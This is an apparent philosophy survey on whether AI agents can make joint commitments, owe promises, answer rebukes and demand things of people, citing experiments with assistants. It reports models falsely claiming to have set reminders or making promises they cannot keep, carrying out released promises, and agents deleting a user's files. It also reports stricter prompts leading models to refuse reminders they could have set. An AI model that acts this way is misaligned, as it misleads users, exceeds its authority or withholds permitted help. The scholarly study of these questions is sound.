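If Hanna closes the conversation on Monday evening, the agent is like a partner who is asleep, and the commitment stands. But if the agent can run only when she writes to it, she has to write before Thursday. Otherwise, she can hardly rebuke it for having no chapters ready.

Suppose the company replaces the model on Tuesday. If the party to the joint commitment was the virtual instance, that party no longer exists, but if it was the thread, it still owes Hanna the chapters, even though the new model may write them better or worse.

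Deleting the thread differs from the endings Carassa and colleagues describe, in which the parties finish the task, negotiate an end or break the agreement. Deletion is more like a death, which leaves Hanna free although nobody has released her. But if she deletes the thread herself, she gets out of the commitment on her own, which by default no party can do. If she then starts a new conversation in which the agent reads notes from the old one, the agent would be like a new employee who finds a predecessor's promise in the files. The employee hasn't made the promise himself, although the firm may still be bound by it.

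Arbel and colleagues want the law to create a party that would last. Their "A-corp" is a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court, and a digital certificate would show which acts were its own. It would survive the deletion of any one agent and would have assets to lose, so it might be the kind of institution that Fenoglio does not rule out. But if Gilbert is right that institutional rights are normatively inert, registering an A-corp would give Hanna a legal claim without giving her a joint commitment. The A-corp could enter one only if it also expressed readiness through the AI systems that run it.

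### Why a party that owes can also demand

Suppose the agent really is a party, and by Wednesday evening Hanna hasn't written the introduction. Gilbert's equivalence between owing and standing tells us only what Hanna can demand of the agent. To show that the agent can also demand something of her, we need the co-authorship argument:

1. If the agent owes Hanna its chapters, Hanna has the standing to demand them.
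2. Hanna has this standing because she and the agent are jointly committed.
3. They are jointly committed only if they created the commitment together.
4. Anyone who helped create a joint commitment has the standing to demand that the other parties conform to it.
5. So the agent has the standing to demand that Hanna do her part.

If Gilbert is right, we can't treat an AI system as bound by its promises and also say that it has no standing to demand anything of anybody, though that arrangement would be convenient.

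One could reject the second premise and find another basis for what the agent owes. In *On the Normativity of Interpersonal Reality*, Carassa and Colombetti (2013) offer an account on which one party can have an obligation to another without being owed anything in return. Bob promises Ann that he will smoke his cigars in the garden, and Ann accepts but doesn't have to do anything. But when two people agree to dance a tango, each is responsible to the other for the success of the whole dance. If the agent had only promised Hanna a bibliography, it might owe her that without her owing it anything. Finishing a report together is more like the tango, because Hanna is also responsible for the whole report and so has a reason to help if the agent can't find a source.

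Even the simple promise leaves the agent with some standing. Gilbert would say the agent could rebuke Hanna for locking it out of the files it needed, just as Laura can rebuke Sam for taking his phone off the hook. Carassa and Colombetti think the power to make promises is a form of second-personal authority, which the parties must have before they promise.

Strasser (2024) proposes in-between categories, such as "asymmetric quasi-social joint action", because philosophers' conditions for agency are so demanding that children, animals and artificial systems all fail them. Perhaps Hanna's agent is a quasi-party that only quasi-owes her the chapters. This may be a fair description of many current systems. But if helping to create the commitment makes the agent owe something in a weakened sense, it should also give the agent the standing to demand something in the same weakened sense.

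Even if the agent had the standing to rebuke Hanna, it might never be justified in using it, and its designers could make sure that it never did. The agent wouldn't need moral rights or feelings to have this standing, since for Gilbert it isn't a moral matter. Hanna could also keep the freedom to drop the project, as Patty did on Fifth Avenue, if she and the agent understood this from the start. The agent would then have no complaint if she dropped it.

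### When the agent speaks only for its deployer

On a more cautious reading, the agent's "Yes, let's" commits the company that deploys it, as a clerk's "We'll deliver on Thursday" commits a shop. Gilbert's account allows this. Hanna could have agreed with the company when she signed up that whatever the agent arranged with her would bind both her and the company, just as Jane let Tom decide for both of them where to go.

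But the agent can't give itself this power. When a chatbot says "A colleague will call you back" and has no way to pass on the request, Tang and colleagues classify the promise as empty, partly because one agent can't directly commit another. If the company states in its terms that the agent's replies bind nobody, it has made no commitment to Hanna, however definite the replies are.

If the company is the party, it still owes Hanna the chapters after it has replaced the model or deleted the thread, which is a considerable advantage for her. If the agent tells her that the introduction is late, it is speaking for the company, just as a shop assistant can ask for payment without being owed the money. On Gilbert's account, the company doesn't need an interest in the introduction to have standing to demand it, though it would be odd for a company to insist on one it had no interest in. More likely,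 the company would let customers stop whenever they like.

List would not accept this reading for every system. List thinks an AI system above some threshold of autonomy is an agent distinct from its makers, who are no more automatically responsible for what it does than parents are for what their adult children do. When a system isn't fit to bear responsibility, List would permit its use in high-stakes settings only if legal representatives took full responsibility for it.

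Hanna might also be the only one who is committed. She would then have made a decision, as Sophia did about lunch, and the agent would be an elaborate tool for carrying it out. This reading best explains why it seems fine for her to say "Never mind, I've changed my mind" without waiting for the agent to agree. But it also implies that she could rebuke only herself on Thursday, and that saying "You said I'd have the chapters today" would only be a way of getting the tool to work.

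Gilbert's account doesn't allow a company to combine these readings. The company can't claim both that the agent's promises are the agent's own, so that the company owes Hanna nothing, and that the agent is only a tool, so that it can't demand anything of her. If the agent is bound by its promise, it has the standing to hold Hanna to her part. If it is only a tool, it owes her nothing, and she has a claim to the chapters under this agreement only if the company is bound.

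## Arguments over whether an AI system can hold second-personal authority or answer a rebuke

On Darwall's account, Hanna could have a complaint against an AI agent even if the two had never agreed to anything. Suppose an agent working for someone else deletes her interview notes from a shared drive to free up space, and she writes to it, "You had no right to delete those." Like the train passenger with the sore foot, she doesn't need to cite a joint commitment.

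Such a message might make no more sense than a demand addressed to a printer. On Darwall's account, Hanna can address a demand to the agent only if the agent can recognise that the demand is legitimate. To answer her rebuke, the agent must also be able to justify what it did, or else admit fault, apologise and change. Even an agent that could do all this might have no authority to make demands of Hanna. Darwall holds that these abilities and this authority belong together, but several philosophers who write about AI separate them.

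### Whether treating a chatbot as an equal is degrading

Darwall's ideas are the basis of a detailed case against treating chatbots as moral equals, which van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, set out. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who make or accept a demand recognise the other party's authority, and presuppose that the other party can recognise theirs.
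2. Current chatbots can't respond to moral reasons or form the attitudes that such recognition requires.
3. So people who treat a chatbot as a moral equal give it a recognition that it can't return.
4. To recognise something's authority over you when it can't recognise yours is to submit to it.
5. People owe it to themselves not to submit in this way.
6. So people who treat chatbots as moral equals offend their own dignity.

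Chatbots have been compared to Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula supposedly wanted to make a consul. Senators who tried to heed the horse's "advice" would have granted it authority over them and received no recognition in return. People are more easily drawn into treating chatbots as equals because chatbots, unlike a horse, produce the usual signs of respect.

Van der Rijt and colleagues accept some uses of chatbots. Someone who asks for the weather forecast in Oslo is giving a command, much as they would to a cash machine. But someone who asks a chatbot to rearrange their week without neglecting their family presupposes that it can judge what counts as neglect. Complaints raise a more serious problem. A passenger who complains about a cancelled train wants a refund and a sincere acknowledgement from the company that it treated her badly. A chatbot can arrange the refund and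 produce the words "I'm very sorry", but it has no attitude for the words to express. Chatbots that act as friends or lovers are the worst case. They may relieve loneliness, but putting one's interests above one's dignity is itself a failure of self-respect.

Van der Rijt and colleagues also discuss a helpdesk chatbot that seems to make a demand. When a customer asks for a human, the chatbot asks why she doesn't try talking to it first. The question may only be coaxing, but it can also seem to insist on a justification. A person who refuses another person's demand ordinarily owes them a reason, so van der Rijt and colleagues think that a chatbot that insists on a reason claims a status it doesn't have. If they are right, the customer can ignore the question without being rude.

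Step 4 is the most doubtful. The senators' humiliation seems to come from Caligula, who forces them to go along with his joke. The other examples work in the same way. A company would degrade its staff by requiring them to ask the cafeteria fridge nicely to keep their food fresh. But a man who chooses to thank his toaster hasn't submitted to it, and van der Rijt and colleagues agree that he does no harm. They can point out that companies now pressure customers into talking to chatbots, but this suggests that the company offends the customer's dignity, not that the customer fails to respect herself.

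Hanna's rebuke fits the argument especially badly, because she is claiming authority over the agent. On Darwall's view, she also presupposes that the agent could hold itself to her demand. If it can't, her rebuke fails because she was mistaken about what the agent can understand, but making that mistake isn't submitting to the agent. Step 4 applies more naturally to someone who treats a chatbot's instructions as binding.

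### What the case against assumes about AI systems

Steps 1, 4 and 5 are moral claims, so no new model could refute them. Step 2 is a claim about chatbots, which van der Rijt and colleagues made in February 2025. They support it with what they call the dominant view, that large language models have no beliefs, desires or experiences and that a chatbot's "I" refers to no unitary agent.

Beckmann and Butlin's 2026 work weakens but doesn't refute the claim about the unitary agent, because the thread of a conversation is a serious candidate for such an agent. The 2026 experiments on who may release an agent from a promise bear more directly on recognising authority. The models readily let anyone cancel a promise, which suggests that they don't register who has a claim on them, but they improved when given a rule, which suggests that they don't lack the ability altogether. Still, following a stated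 rule about authority is less than seeing for oneself why someone has it.

Step 2 combines a claim about what chatbots do with a claim about the attitudes behind their behaviour, so better behaviour alone can't refute it. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, defends a similar verdict on existing systems, arguing that they have no mental states and only minimal moral competence. But Semler thinks AI systems could in principle be moral agents without being conscious. Van der Rijt and colleagues also limit their conclusion to current chatbots. If a later system could return people's recognition, the argument from reciprocity would no longer give people a reason to withhold recognition from it.

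### What a corporation needs to answer a rebuke

People already rebuke corporations, which presumably feel nothing. In April 2017, David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, was seriously injured when he was dragged off a United Airlines flight. The airline at first tried to blame him, which made the public angrier. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm use Darwall's theory in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons* to work out what a corporation would need to be a proper target of such anger, without claiming that any corporation has it.

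In their view, people must be able to form reactive attitudes towards the corporation and start a dialogue with it by expressing them. The corporation must also be able to acknowledge other people's authority. This means treating them as sources of reasons, considering its conduct from their standpoint, and responding by either justifying that conduct or admitting fault, making amends and changing its behaviour.

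Treating people as sources of reasons means giving weight to their claims because they made them. Morrison and colleagues imagine a charity, ImpactCo, that can't do this. When it learns that a staff member has sexually abused children at one of its schools, it weighs justice for the children against the donations it might lose, and covers up the abuse. ImpactCo can reason about its goals and act on them, but it can take the victims into account only insofar as they affect its mission.

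An agent that restored Hanna's notes only because angry users give low ratings would resemble ImpactCo. Morrison and colleagues hold that a corporation lacks second-personal competence if its procedures require it to always deny liability. By the same reasoning, an agent that always admitted fault would lack it too, because it wouldn't be considering whether it was at fault. If Hanna had deleted the notes herself and forgotten, a competent agent would tell her so.

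A chatbot seems easier to talk to than a corporation. People can address a corporation only through some forum, such as a contact form, a court or social media, and the corporation must have a process for its decision-makers to consider what people say there. Hanna can address the agent directly, but her rebuke may affect only that conversation. Unless the agent keeps a record, or its developer uses the exchange in training, the same model may delete someone else's notes tomorrow.

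Morrison and colleagues argue that a corporation can consider its conduct from a victim's standpoint by combining the judgements of its members, who can each do this as human beings. An AI system has no members, so this part of the corporate model doesn't carry over to AI. List replies that different mechanisms can produce the same responsiveness to reasons, so an AI system may still be able to consider a victim's standpoint. But the evidence that it can would have to come from the system itself.

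Knudsen (2025), in *Groups and Second-Person Competence*, proposes a stricter test, designed for loosely organised groups such as beachgoers who could save a drowning swimmer together. To pass, a group must be able to sympathise with others, act on its sympathy, and assess its own conduct through attitudes such as guilt. Sympathy here includes a rough understanding of what the other person's situation is like and emotional concern for her. Hanna's agent may understand well enough what losing the notes means for her research, but it is much less clear that the loss could distress the agent.

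Knudsen's test suits Knudsen's own theory, which bases second-personal reasons on the interests of others. It seems too strict for Darwall's, because a debtor who feels nothing for his creditor can still recognise that she may demand her money. But Knudsen also usefully points out that having any capacity involves exercising it across a wide range of circumstances and adjusting as they change. One well-worded apology is therefore weak evidence that an agent can answer rebukes.

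### Whether an AI system can show a lack of good will

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte 2024) defends a kind of blame that requires much less of its target. In its example, Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, finds a man lying in a dark, narrow lane. Stopping or turning round would take time, and nobody is watching, not even his passengers, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal, does the same thing in the same situation. If Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations, it seems that Tesber must be too, unless "indifferent" is only a metaphor when applied to a machine.

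They argue that it isn't a metaphor:

1. An agent is blameworthy for what it does if this is explained by its lacking an intrinsic desire for something right or good.
2. AI systems like Tesber can have intrinsic desires.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.
4. The lack of this desire explains why Tesber runs the man over.
5. So Tesber is blameworthy for running him over.

For step 2, they go through the main theories of desire. Some philosophers think desires are dispositions to act, and others think they are states whose function is to cause certain actions. On a third theory, an agent desires whatever its learning system treats as a reward. On all three theories, Tesber can desire profit, at least if it learns by reinforcement. Whether it can is unclear only on the theory that desires are dispositions to have feelings.

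Step 4 needs care because countless absences make no difference. For example, the crops failed because the rains didn't come, not because aliens failed to bring eternal life to Earth. Altehenger and colleagues therefore require a nearby possibility in which the missing thing is present and changes the outcome. Tesber meets this requirement because its engineers could easily have given it a desire not to kill. Altehenger and colleagues think a toddler doesn't meet it, because in no nearby possibility does a toddler have such a sophisticated desire.

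This makes Tesber blameworthy partly because someone else could have built it differently, which sounds more like a reason to blame the engineers. Altehenger and colleagues allow that the engineers may be blameworthy too. They add that someone can be ruthless whatever made him so, as Travis would be even if a terrible childhood or evil neuroscientists had caused it. That seems right, but it leaves open whether he should have to answer for his ruthlessness.

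When Altehenger and colleagues call Tesber "blameworthy", they mean only that it is fitting to disapprove of Tesber and think badly of it because of what it did. Their argument doesn't imply that anyone may punish it, or that it owes anyone an explanation. Many philosophers think psychopaths can be blameworthy in this sense, though Morrison and colleagues hold that psychopaths aren't moral agents because they don't acknowledge other people's authority. Darwall holds that disapproval isn't blame unless it addresses a demand. So Tesber could lack good will in the way Altehenger and colleagues describe and still be unable to answer a rebuke.

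### Reasons to blame a system that isn't blameworthy

Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that it can make sense to blame AI systems, even if they are never blameworthy, because of what blame does for people. People who blame a self-driving car for putting speed above pedestrians' safety protest against its priorities, show one another what they stand for, and begin a discussion of how cars should behave. If a robot waiter serves white customers first, a bystander who objects shows solidarity with the other customers, whether or not the robot understands any of this. For similar reasons, people condemn slaveholders who died long ago.

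Altehenger and Menges add that unfairness is normally a reason not to blame those who don't deserve it, because blame hurts. If blame can't hurt an AI system, that reason doesn't apply. They accept that blaming the system might let its manufacturer off too easily, and claim only that there is some reason to blame it, which other reasons may outweigh.

Altehenger and Menges's argument is plausible, but it has little bearing on standing. Strawson and Darwall would say that the benefits it describes are the wrong sort of reason for holding anyone responsible, and Altehenger and Menges themselves say that blame is fully appropriate only if its target is blameworthy. A rebuke also has to be meant for the wrongdoer, but the bystander's words are mainly meant for the other customers.

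They doubted that AI systems of the time, including ChatGPT, could take part in such an exchange, because the systems couldn't explain or justify how they reached their decisions. The journal accepted their paper in April 2023. Current agents readily give reasons when people challenge them. Those reasons may not be the ones that produced the behaviour, but a reason can justify an action without having caused it. If the agent tells Hanna that it deleted only duplicates, and she finds the originals in another folder, it has justified the deletion even if nobody can trace the computation behind it. She may still wonder whether it checked for the originals *before* deleting anything, because if it didn't, it disregarded her claim and was lucky that the originals existed.

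### Whether accepting a rebuke requires guilt

Darwall thinks that people who accept that they are culpable feel guilty, which seems to rule out an agent that can't feel anything. Morrison and colleagues discuss two arguments for such a requirement. Sepinwall holds that people blame wrongdoers to make them feel guilty, because the discomfort leads them to change. But if guilt matters only because it changes behaviour, anything else that worked as well would do. Morrison and colleagues also question whether the useful effects of guilt belong to the logic of blame.

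David Shoemaker's argument is harder to answer. He thinks an angry victim wants remorse, which he defines as "the painful acknowledgement of what I did to you from your perspective", and that without the pain the victim could never be sure the acknowledgement was sincere. Morrison and colleagues reply that nobody can observe another person's feelings directly either, so victims always have to rely on signals, such as whether the offender makes amends and changes.

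This reply addresses the difficulty of detecting remorse, but not the possibility that there is none. A victim may be unsure whether a human offender feels remorse, but she can be confident that an oil company doesn't. Semler makes a similar point about friendship with AI. People can judge one another's feelings from behaviour because they already know that human beings have feelings, and they can't assume this about a machine.

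Semler argues that an artificial agent could be morally responsible without being conscious, but couldn't give people everything they want from holding someone responsible. After an oil spill, a company can pay compensation and review its safety procedures, but people also want someone to feel terrible about it. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a corporation can do what a guilty person does, including focusing on its own failure, making amends and correcting whatever caused it. Semler agrees that this is sometimes enough. If a mechanic unfairly puts Mel's car at the back of the queue, Mel may be owed compensation, but the mechanic doesn't obviously have to feel bad.

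The disagreement shrinks if we distinguish answering a rebuke from earning forgiveness. Imagine a doctor whose medication has temporarily numbed all her emotions. A patient rebukes her for misreading a scan. She checks it, admits that she was careless, apologises without excuses, arranges treatment and changes how she works. She has surely answered the rebuke, though the patient may find it hard to forgive someone who feels nothing. One could object that she remembers guilt and an AI system has never felt it, but it isn't clear why she would need that memory to see that the patient's complaint was justified.

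Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, rejects the common argument that a machine without feelings must lack emotions, but doesn't claim to have shown decisively that machines can have them. If emotions don't require feelings, an AI system might be capable of something that could properly be called guilt, though Shoemaker would still say that it lacked the pain.

### Whether a system that can answer can also make demands

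Darwall argues that everyone who can hold themselves to demands has equal authority to make them. If his argument works, an AI agent that can really answer Hanna's rebuke also has the authority to make demands of her.

Semler draws the opposite conclusion about artificial moral agents that aren't conscious. They could wrong people, for example by violating someone's privacy, but nobody could wrong them, because they have no wellbeing to damage and no rights to violate. People could permissibly destroy them, reprogram them repeatedly, or even punish them for wrongs they didn't commit, as long as this produced good results.

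On Semler's view, people stand to AI agents as an aristocrat stands to servants who he thinks must answer to him but can demand nothing of him. People have a better reason for this view than he does, since servants have lives that can go well or badly. But permission to punish an innocent agent is hard to combine with treating it as responsible. An agent that can recognise a justified rebuke can also recognise an unjustified one. If Hanna accuses it of deleting notes it never touched, it can reply that it didn't, and she would be wrong to dismiss this reply on the ground that the agent can't suffer. The agent seems to have at least the standing to contest the charge, though that is much less than a person's full authority.

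Antill (2024) argues in *Robots and reactive attitudes* that sophisticated AI systems could have moral status even if they weren't conscious, because they could be fitting objects of reactive attitudes such as love. This would undermine Semler's claim that people owe such systems nothing. But it wouldn't show that the systems could demand anything, since parents love a newborn baby long before it can make demands.

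An AI system might also make demands on behalf of everyone, using what Darwall calls representative authority. Suppose Hanna asks her agent to invent an interview, and it replies, "You mustn't do that. It would be fraud." She can accept this as she would a note in a research handbook, because the reason is good whoever points it out. The agent might also be stating the rules of the company that runs it. Its own authority matters only to whether she owes *it* an answer. If it lacks second-personal competence, she doesn't, but inventing the interview would still be wrong.

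### Systems that people can copy or replace

People can hold an agent to account only if they can find it again. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, therefore concentrate on agents that keep running and remember past interactions, rather than on the underlying models. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there may be no person to hold responsible.

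They find a precedent in maritime law. A ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and have it sold to pay the claim. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. But software, unlike a ship, can be copied, and an operator who had kept a copy could start it again elsewhere, so the money would be a better target.

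Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer because it is useful. On this view, a community could make an agent liable without deciding whether it was conscious or rational. Hanna might get compensation for her notes this way, but being liable doesn't require being able to accept a rebuke. A court can arrest a ship, for example, though a ship can't accept one. Darwall would say that a community can confer legal liability but not the basic authority of a person, which nobody confers.

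Copying also makes it harder to say who should answer. Suppose the operator copies the agent, and then one of the two copies deletes Hanna's notes. The other has the same goals and would have done the same in its place. Hanna might think equally badly of both, but she can rebuke only the one that did it, just as she couldn't rebuke a thief's identical twin for the theft. If the operator instead copies the agent after the deletion, both copies have the deletion in their past. Knudsen notes that someone who tells their family "Y'all owe me an apology!" may want an apology from each of them or one from all of them together. Hanna's demand would be unclear in the same way. A single apology would probably satisfy her, but both copies would need to change.

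The corporate comparison is more helpful if the operator replaces the model. Morrison and colleagues point out that large corporations have procedures and cultures that survive changes of staff. In 2015, after criticism of Coca-Cola's approach to obesity research, the company's chief executive acknowledged fault and promised reforms, and those promises needn't lapse when he leaves. An AI service that kept records of complaints and acted on them could be answerable in the same way, whichever model it ran.

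Replacing the model doesn't answer a rebuke, however. If the new one never deletes other people's files, Hanna's notes are safer, but nobody has accepted that she was right to complain. Retraining the old model is a less clear case, but the rebuke might lead the developer to change the model without the model ever recognising that the rebuke was justified. Darwall's account requires the agent to hold itself to the demand. An agent that accepted Hanna's complaint, wrote itself a rule against deleting other people's files without asking, and kept to it in later conversations would come closer to this, even if retraining were more reliable. But if the operator can erase the rule, the agent's promise to change is worth little unless the operator makes it too.

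## Tests of AI systems and of people's reactions to them

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can tell who may cancel a promise. Wei and colleagues tested six language models as the shared assistant of an office team in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (October 2026).

### Who may cancel an assistant's promise

In one episode, an analyst called Alice asks the assistant to book a meeting room named Maple for Friday once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. Bob, an engineer with the same manager as Alice, then tells it not to book the room. The assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, privately asks Alice whether she still needs Maple. She says she does, so the assistant tells Bob that and goes back to answering other people's questions. When a program announces that the agenda is final, the assistant checks that the room is free, books it and tells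 Alice.

Wei and colleagues describe a promise as an agent *A* owing a recipient *y* an action *α* once a condition *φ* holds. The people with standing over the promise are *y*, anyone *y* has named to decide about it, and anyone the operator's policy allows to release it. This is only the standing to release *A* from the promise, which Darwall counts as part of individual authority.

The episodes cover fifteen situations. The speaker may be Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot. The speaker may cancel outright, drop a hint, report that Alice has changed her mind, or claim that the room is closed. A good assistant should ask Alice about the report and look up whether the room is closed. Combining the fifteen situations with eight tasks, three wordings, a short or long wait, and the presence or absence of a written rule gives 1,440 episodes.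 The results exclude the two tasks used for tuning, which leaves 1,080 episodes.

An assistant can err by dropping a promise because someone without standing told it to, or by carrying out a promise after someone with standing has released it from the promise. Neither error rate means much on its own, because an assistant that never dropped a promise would avoid the first error, and one that dropped every promise would avoid the second.

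Under the written rule, only the person who made a request, or someone they have named, may cancel it. Managers do not have this power by default, and the assistant should check with the requester if anyone else tries to cancel. In another experiment, five of the models also kept a ledger of their promises and what happened to each one. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Carried out a released promise (no rule / rule) | Dropped a promise on the wrong person's word without asking (no rule / rule) | Fully correct (no rule / rule / rule and ledger) |
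|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 / 62 | 18 / 13 | 32 / 44 / 48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 / 43 | 19 / 5 | 36 / 59 / 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 / 25 | 61 / 56 | 25 / 35 / 40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 / 49 | 58 / 24 | 29 / 49 / 83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 / 8 | 64 / 21 | 35 / 63 / 73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 / 0 | 28 / 1 | 50 / 81 / not run |

Llama's figures for dropping promises mostly reflect forgetting, since without the rule it also dropped 64 percent of the promises nobody had tried to cancel.

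Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma mostly erred by carrying out promises they had been released from. They would acknowledge the cancellation ("Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday.") and then book the room a few turns later, when the agenda was final. Gilbert thinks both parties must normally agree to end a joint commitment, but this doesn't excuse the models, because they had accepted the release.

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol kept track of cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone. When they had no rule to go by and a colleague of Alice's told them outright to drop the task, Qwen dropped it in 89 percent of runs and Sol in 83 percent. Sol was less likely to drop the promise when a colleague only hinted that it should (22 percent), but it still did so after 86 percent of the manager's hints. Letting Gemma reason before it answered moved its results toward those of the larger models. It carried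 out 9 percent of released promises instead of 53 percent, but dropped more promises when the wrong person cancelled them.

In another situation, Alice cancels and Bob then tells the assistant to go ahead with her request after all. Without the rule, five of the models obeyed Bob in 67 to 100 percent of runs, while Sol did so in 8 percent. Wei and colleagues count this as an error because Bob can't revive a promise that Alice has released. He can't, but he can presumably ask a shared assistant for a room on his own behalf, so obeying him isn't always unreasonable. The models also often acted immediately, before the agenda was final, which is harder to excuse.

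The ledger helped the models drop released promises but made them more likely to accept cancellations from people without standing. With a ledger but no rule, Gemma carried out only 4 percent of released promises, but in 84 percent of runs it recorded cancellations by people without standing as valid releases and then acted on those records. The models needed the rule to identify who could release a promise and the ledger to track that person's decision. GPT-6 Luna gained most from having both.

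### Why tracking standing is not having it

An assistant that passes this test knows something that a party to an agreement needs to know, but this knowledge does not by itself mean that anyone owes the assistant anything. A clerk at a land registry can say exactly who may discharge each mortgage in the county, even though none of the borrowers owes the clerk anything.

On Gilbert's account, the assistant has standing only if it joined in creating a commitment. The test can't show that it did, because the models never chose to make the promises. Wei and colleagues wrote them and inserted them into the conversations. A more informative test would let each model decide what to promise, and then check whether it treated those promises differently from inserted ones.

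On Darwall's account, the assistant would need to respect Alice's authority because it is legitimate. A model that follows the written rule may only be obeying its operator. A version of the test that replaced the rule with a principle gives slightly better evidence of such respect. The principle was that a promise belongs to the person who received it, and only they, or someone they name, can release it. This didn't tell the models to check with anyone, yet the rate at which Sol dropped promises on the wrong person's word fell from 28 to 7 percent. Experimenters could also give models an arbitrary rule, such as that anyone whose name begins with B may cancel a promise. A model that followed this rule just as readily would seem to care about the operator's instructions and not about Alice.

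The test also includes no episode designed to show what an assistant does when someone owes *it* something, though one task comes close by accident. Someone asks the assistant to post an announcement but never supplies the text. Sol asked for the text, the scripted reply confirmed only that the person still wanted the post, and Sol never posted anything. A human colleague might well have made a demand by answering, "You still haven't sent me the text." An experiment could check whether models make such demands and whether they address them to the right person.

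### Promises that an assistant has no means to keep

An assistant can respect Alice's authority and still let her down by promising something it can't do. Tang and colleagues counted such empty promises, along with replies that falsely claimed to have already done something, such as setting a reminder. When the small models had no tools, 45.9 percent of their replies failed in one of these two ways. The failure rate was highest, at 82 percent, for requests to remember something for next time. The program that labelled the replies tended to overcount failures, but even if it was wrong every time it disagreed with the human labellers, at least 31.5 percent of the replies were failures.

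Companies seldom tell a model whether it will run again after the conversation. Tang and colleagues found that stating this in plain sentences cut the small models' failures to 25 percent when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Stricter instructions, which named the right tool and forbade promises without it, worked better but also led models with a scheduler to refuse more of the reminders they could have set. Having a second program check each reply and make the model rewrite the bad ones worked best, lowering the failure rate without tools by 42.5 percentage points.

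Rewriting protects users, but a corrected reply is evidence about the company's checks, not evidence that the model understood what it was offering. So if someone misses a rent payment because a reminder never came, the company seems the better target for a rebuke. It could have known what its assistant was able to do, and it often hadn't told the assistant.

### Agents that give and demand accounts

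In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) propose building agents that can explain themselves when called to account and can call others to account. They report no experiment. They take a three-stage process from research on human institutions, in which one party gives an account, the other questions it, and the questioner then reaches a judgement and may impose a sanction or remedy.

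In one example, a supply robot working after an earthquake gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route and meets an obstacle that isn't on its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and the wounded get much worse. The human operator asks the robot why it didn't request a new aerial survey. It replies that its rules allow this only if its map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator accepts the answer, lowers the limit to one hour, and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often. Some days later, several drones break down. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator never asked a maintenance technician about postponing the maintenance.

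The robot's answer has the form of a good reply to a rebuke because it justifies what the robot did. But Cranefield and Oren expect agents to take accountability seriously mainly to avoid sanctions. An agent with no other motive would be like ImpactCo, the charity that could consider its victims only to the extent that they affected its mission. Darwall would say that such an agent responds to the threat behind a demand rather than to the demand itself.

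Only human beings demand accounts in the earthquake story, but Cranefield and Oren want agents to do it as well. An agent would have to decide whether an inquiry was worth the effort. In their example, a taxi gets its passenger to the airport 31 minutes late, and complaining may not be worthwhile unless the passenger has missed an expensive flight. This is a sensible way to decide whether to *use* one's standing, but it can't establish that one has it. A pedestrian who watched the taxi arrive could do the same calculation and find that a complaint would greatly improve the city's taxis, but the driver still wouldn't have owed the pedestrian the ride. Designers would have to give the agent its place in the relationship before it had any standing to use.

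### Robots that object and rebuke

If someone orders a robot to destroy a notebook and it asks "The red one or the green one?", the question implies that it is willing to destroy one. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) reports that earlier work by Jackson, Williams and others found that implications like this can weaken people's own moral norms. The paper describes a robot that instead answers that it can't destroy either notebook because destroying things is forbidden.

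Jackson and colleagues found in 2019 that people like a robot less if the politeness of its refusal doesn't match the seriousness of what they asked for. So people seem to judge a robot's refusals partly by their tone, as they do with one another. But someone can dislike a rebuke because it was too harsh or because the speaker lacked the standing to make it, and likeability ratings don't show which reason applies.

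In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) draw on Confucian ethics to argue that a robot should be willing not only to refuse but also to rebuke people who propose to violate shared norms, even when doing so is somewhat impolite, because rebukes help people develop morally. Whether they do may depend on how shame works. In *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, Elder (2023) notes that English-speaking philosophers and psychologists mostly assume that shame is destructive, while the Confucian tradition connects it with moral growth. Elder sees experiments with robots as a chance to study shame without the complications of a relationship between two people.

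Even if robots' rebukes improved everyone who heard them, that would only be a reason to build such robots. It wouldn't give the robots standing to rebuke, just as expertise in Chinese cooking doesn't give anyone authority over your dinner. Zhu and colleagues' robot would mostly be defending shared norms, so it would need something like representative authority, and nobody would have to think that anyone had wronged the robot itself.

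Researchers could test whether people grant robots any special standing by having a robot rebuke someone for breaking an agreement with it. A second robot that had no part in the agreement would rebuke the person in the same words. If people apologised to the first robot but told the second to mind its own business, they would be treating the first as a partner. If they reacted the same way to both, they would more likely be responding to the content of the rebuke, or just to being scolded.

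### Feeling committed to a robot

In *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, Michael and Salice (2016) distinguish being committed from having a sense of commitment. In the strict sense, one person is committed to another if she has assured him that she will do something, he has acknowledged this, and all of this is common knowledge between them. A sense of commitment requires much less. For example, if Sam picks up a ball while tidying the living room and his dog bounds over to play, Sam may feel obliged to throw it although he has agreed to nothing.

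Michael and Salice use this distinction to get around the objection that robots can't commit themselves. They leave open whether robots can, and ask how to design robots that people *treat* as committed or feel committed to. Powell and Michael, in *Feeling committed to a robot*, explain why designers might want this. People might be more patient when such a robot works badly, more alert when it works so well that the job is dull, and more willing to make an effort to teach it.

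A series of experiments used a computer game that grew steadily more boring. The player steered a snake left and right while a partner steered it up and down, and together they collected apples, which appeared more and more slowly. Before each round, the partner seemed to solve an easy or a hard puzzle to unlock the game. The player could end the round at any time. The partner was actually always the same kind of algorithm, and nobody was solving puzzles.

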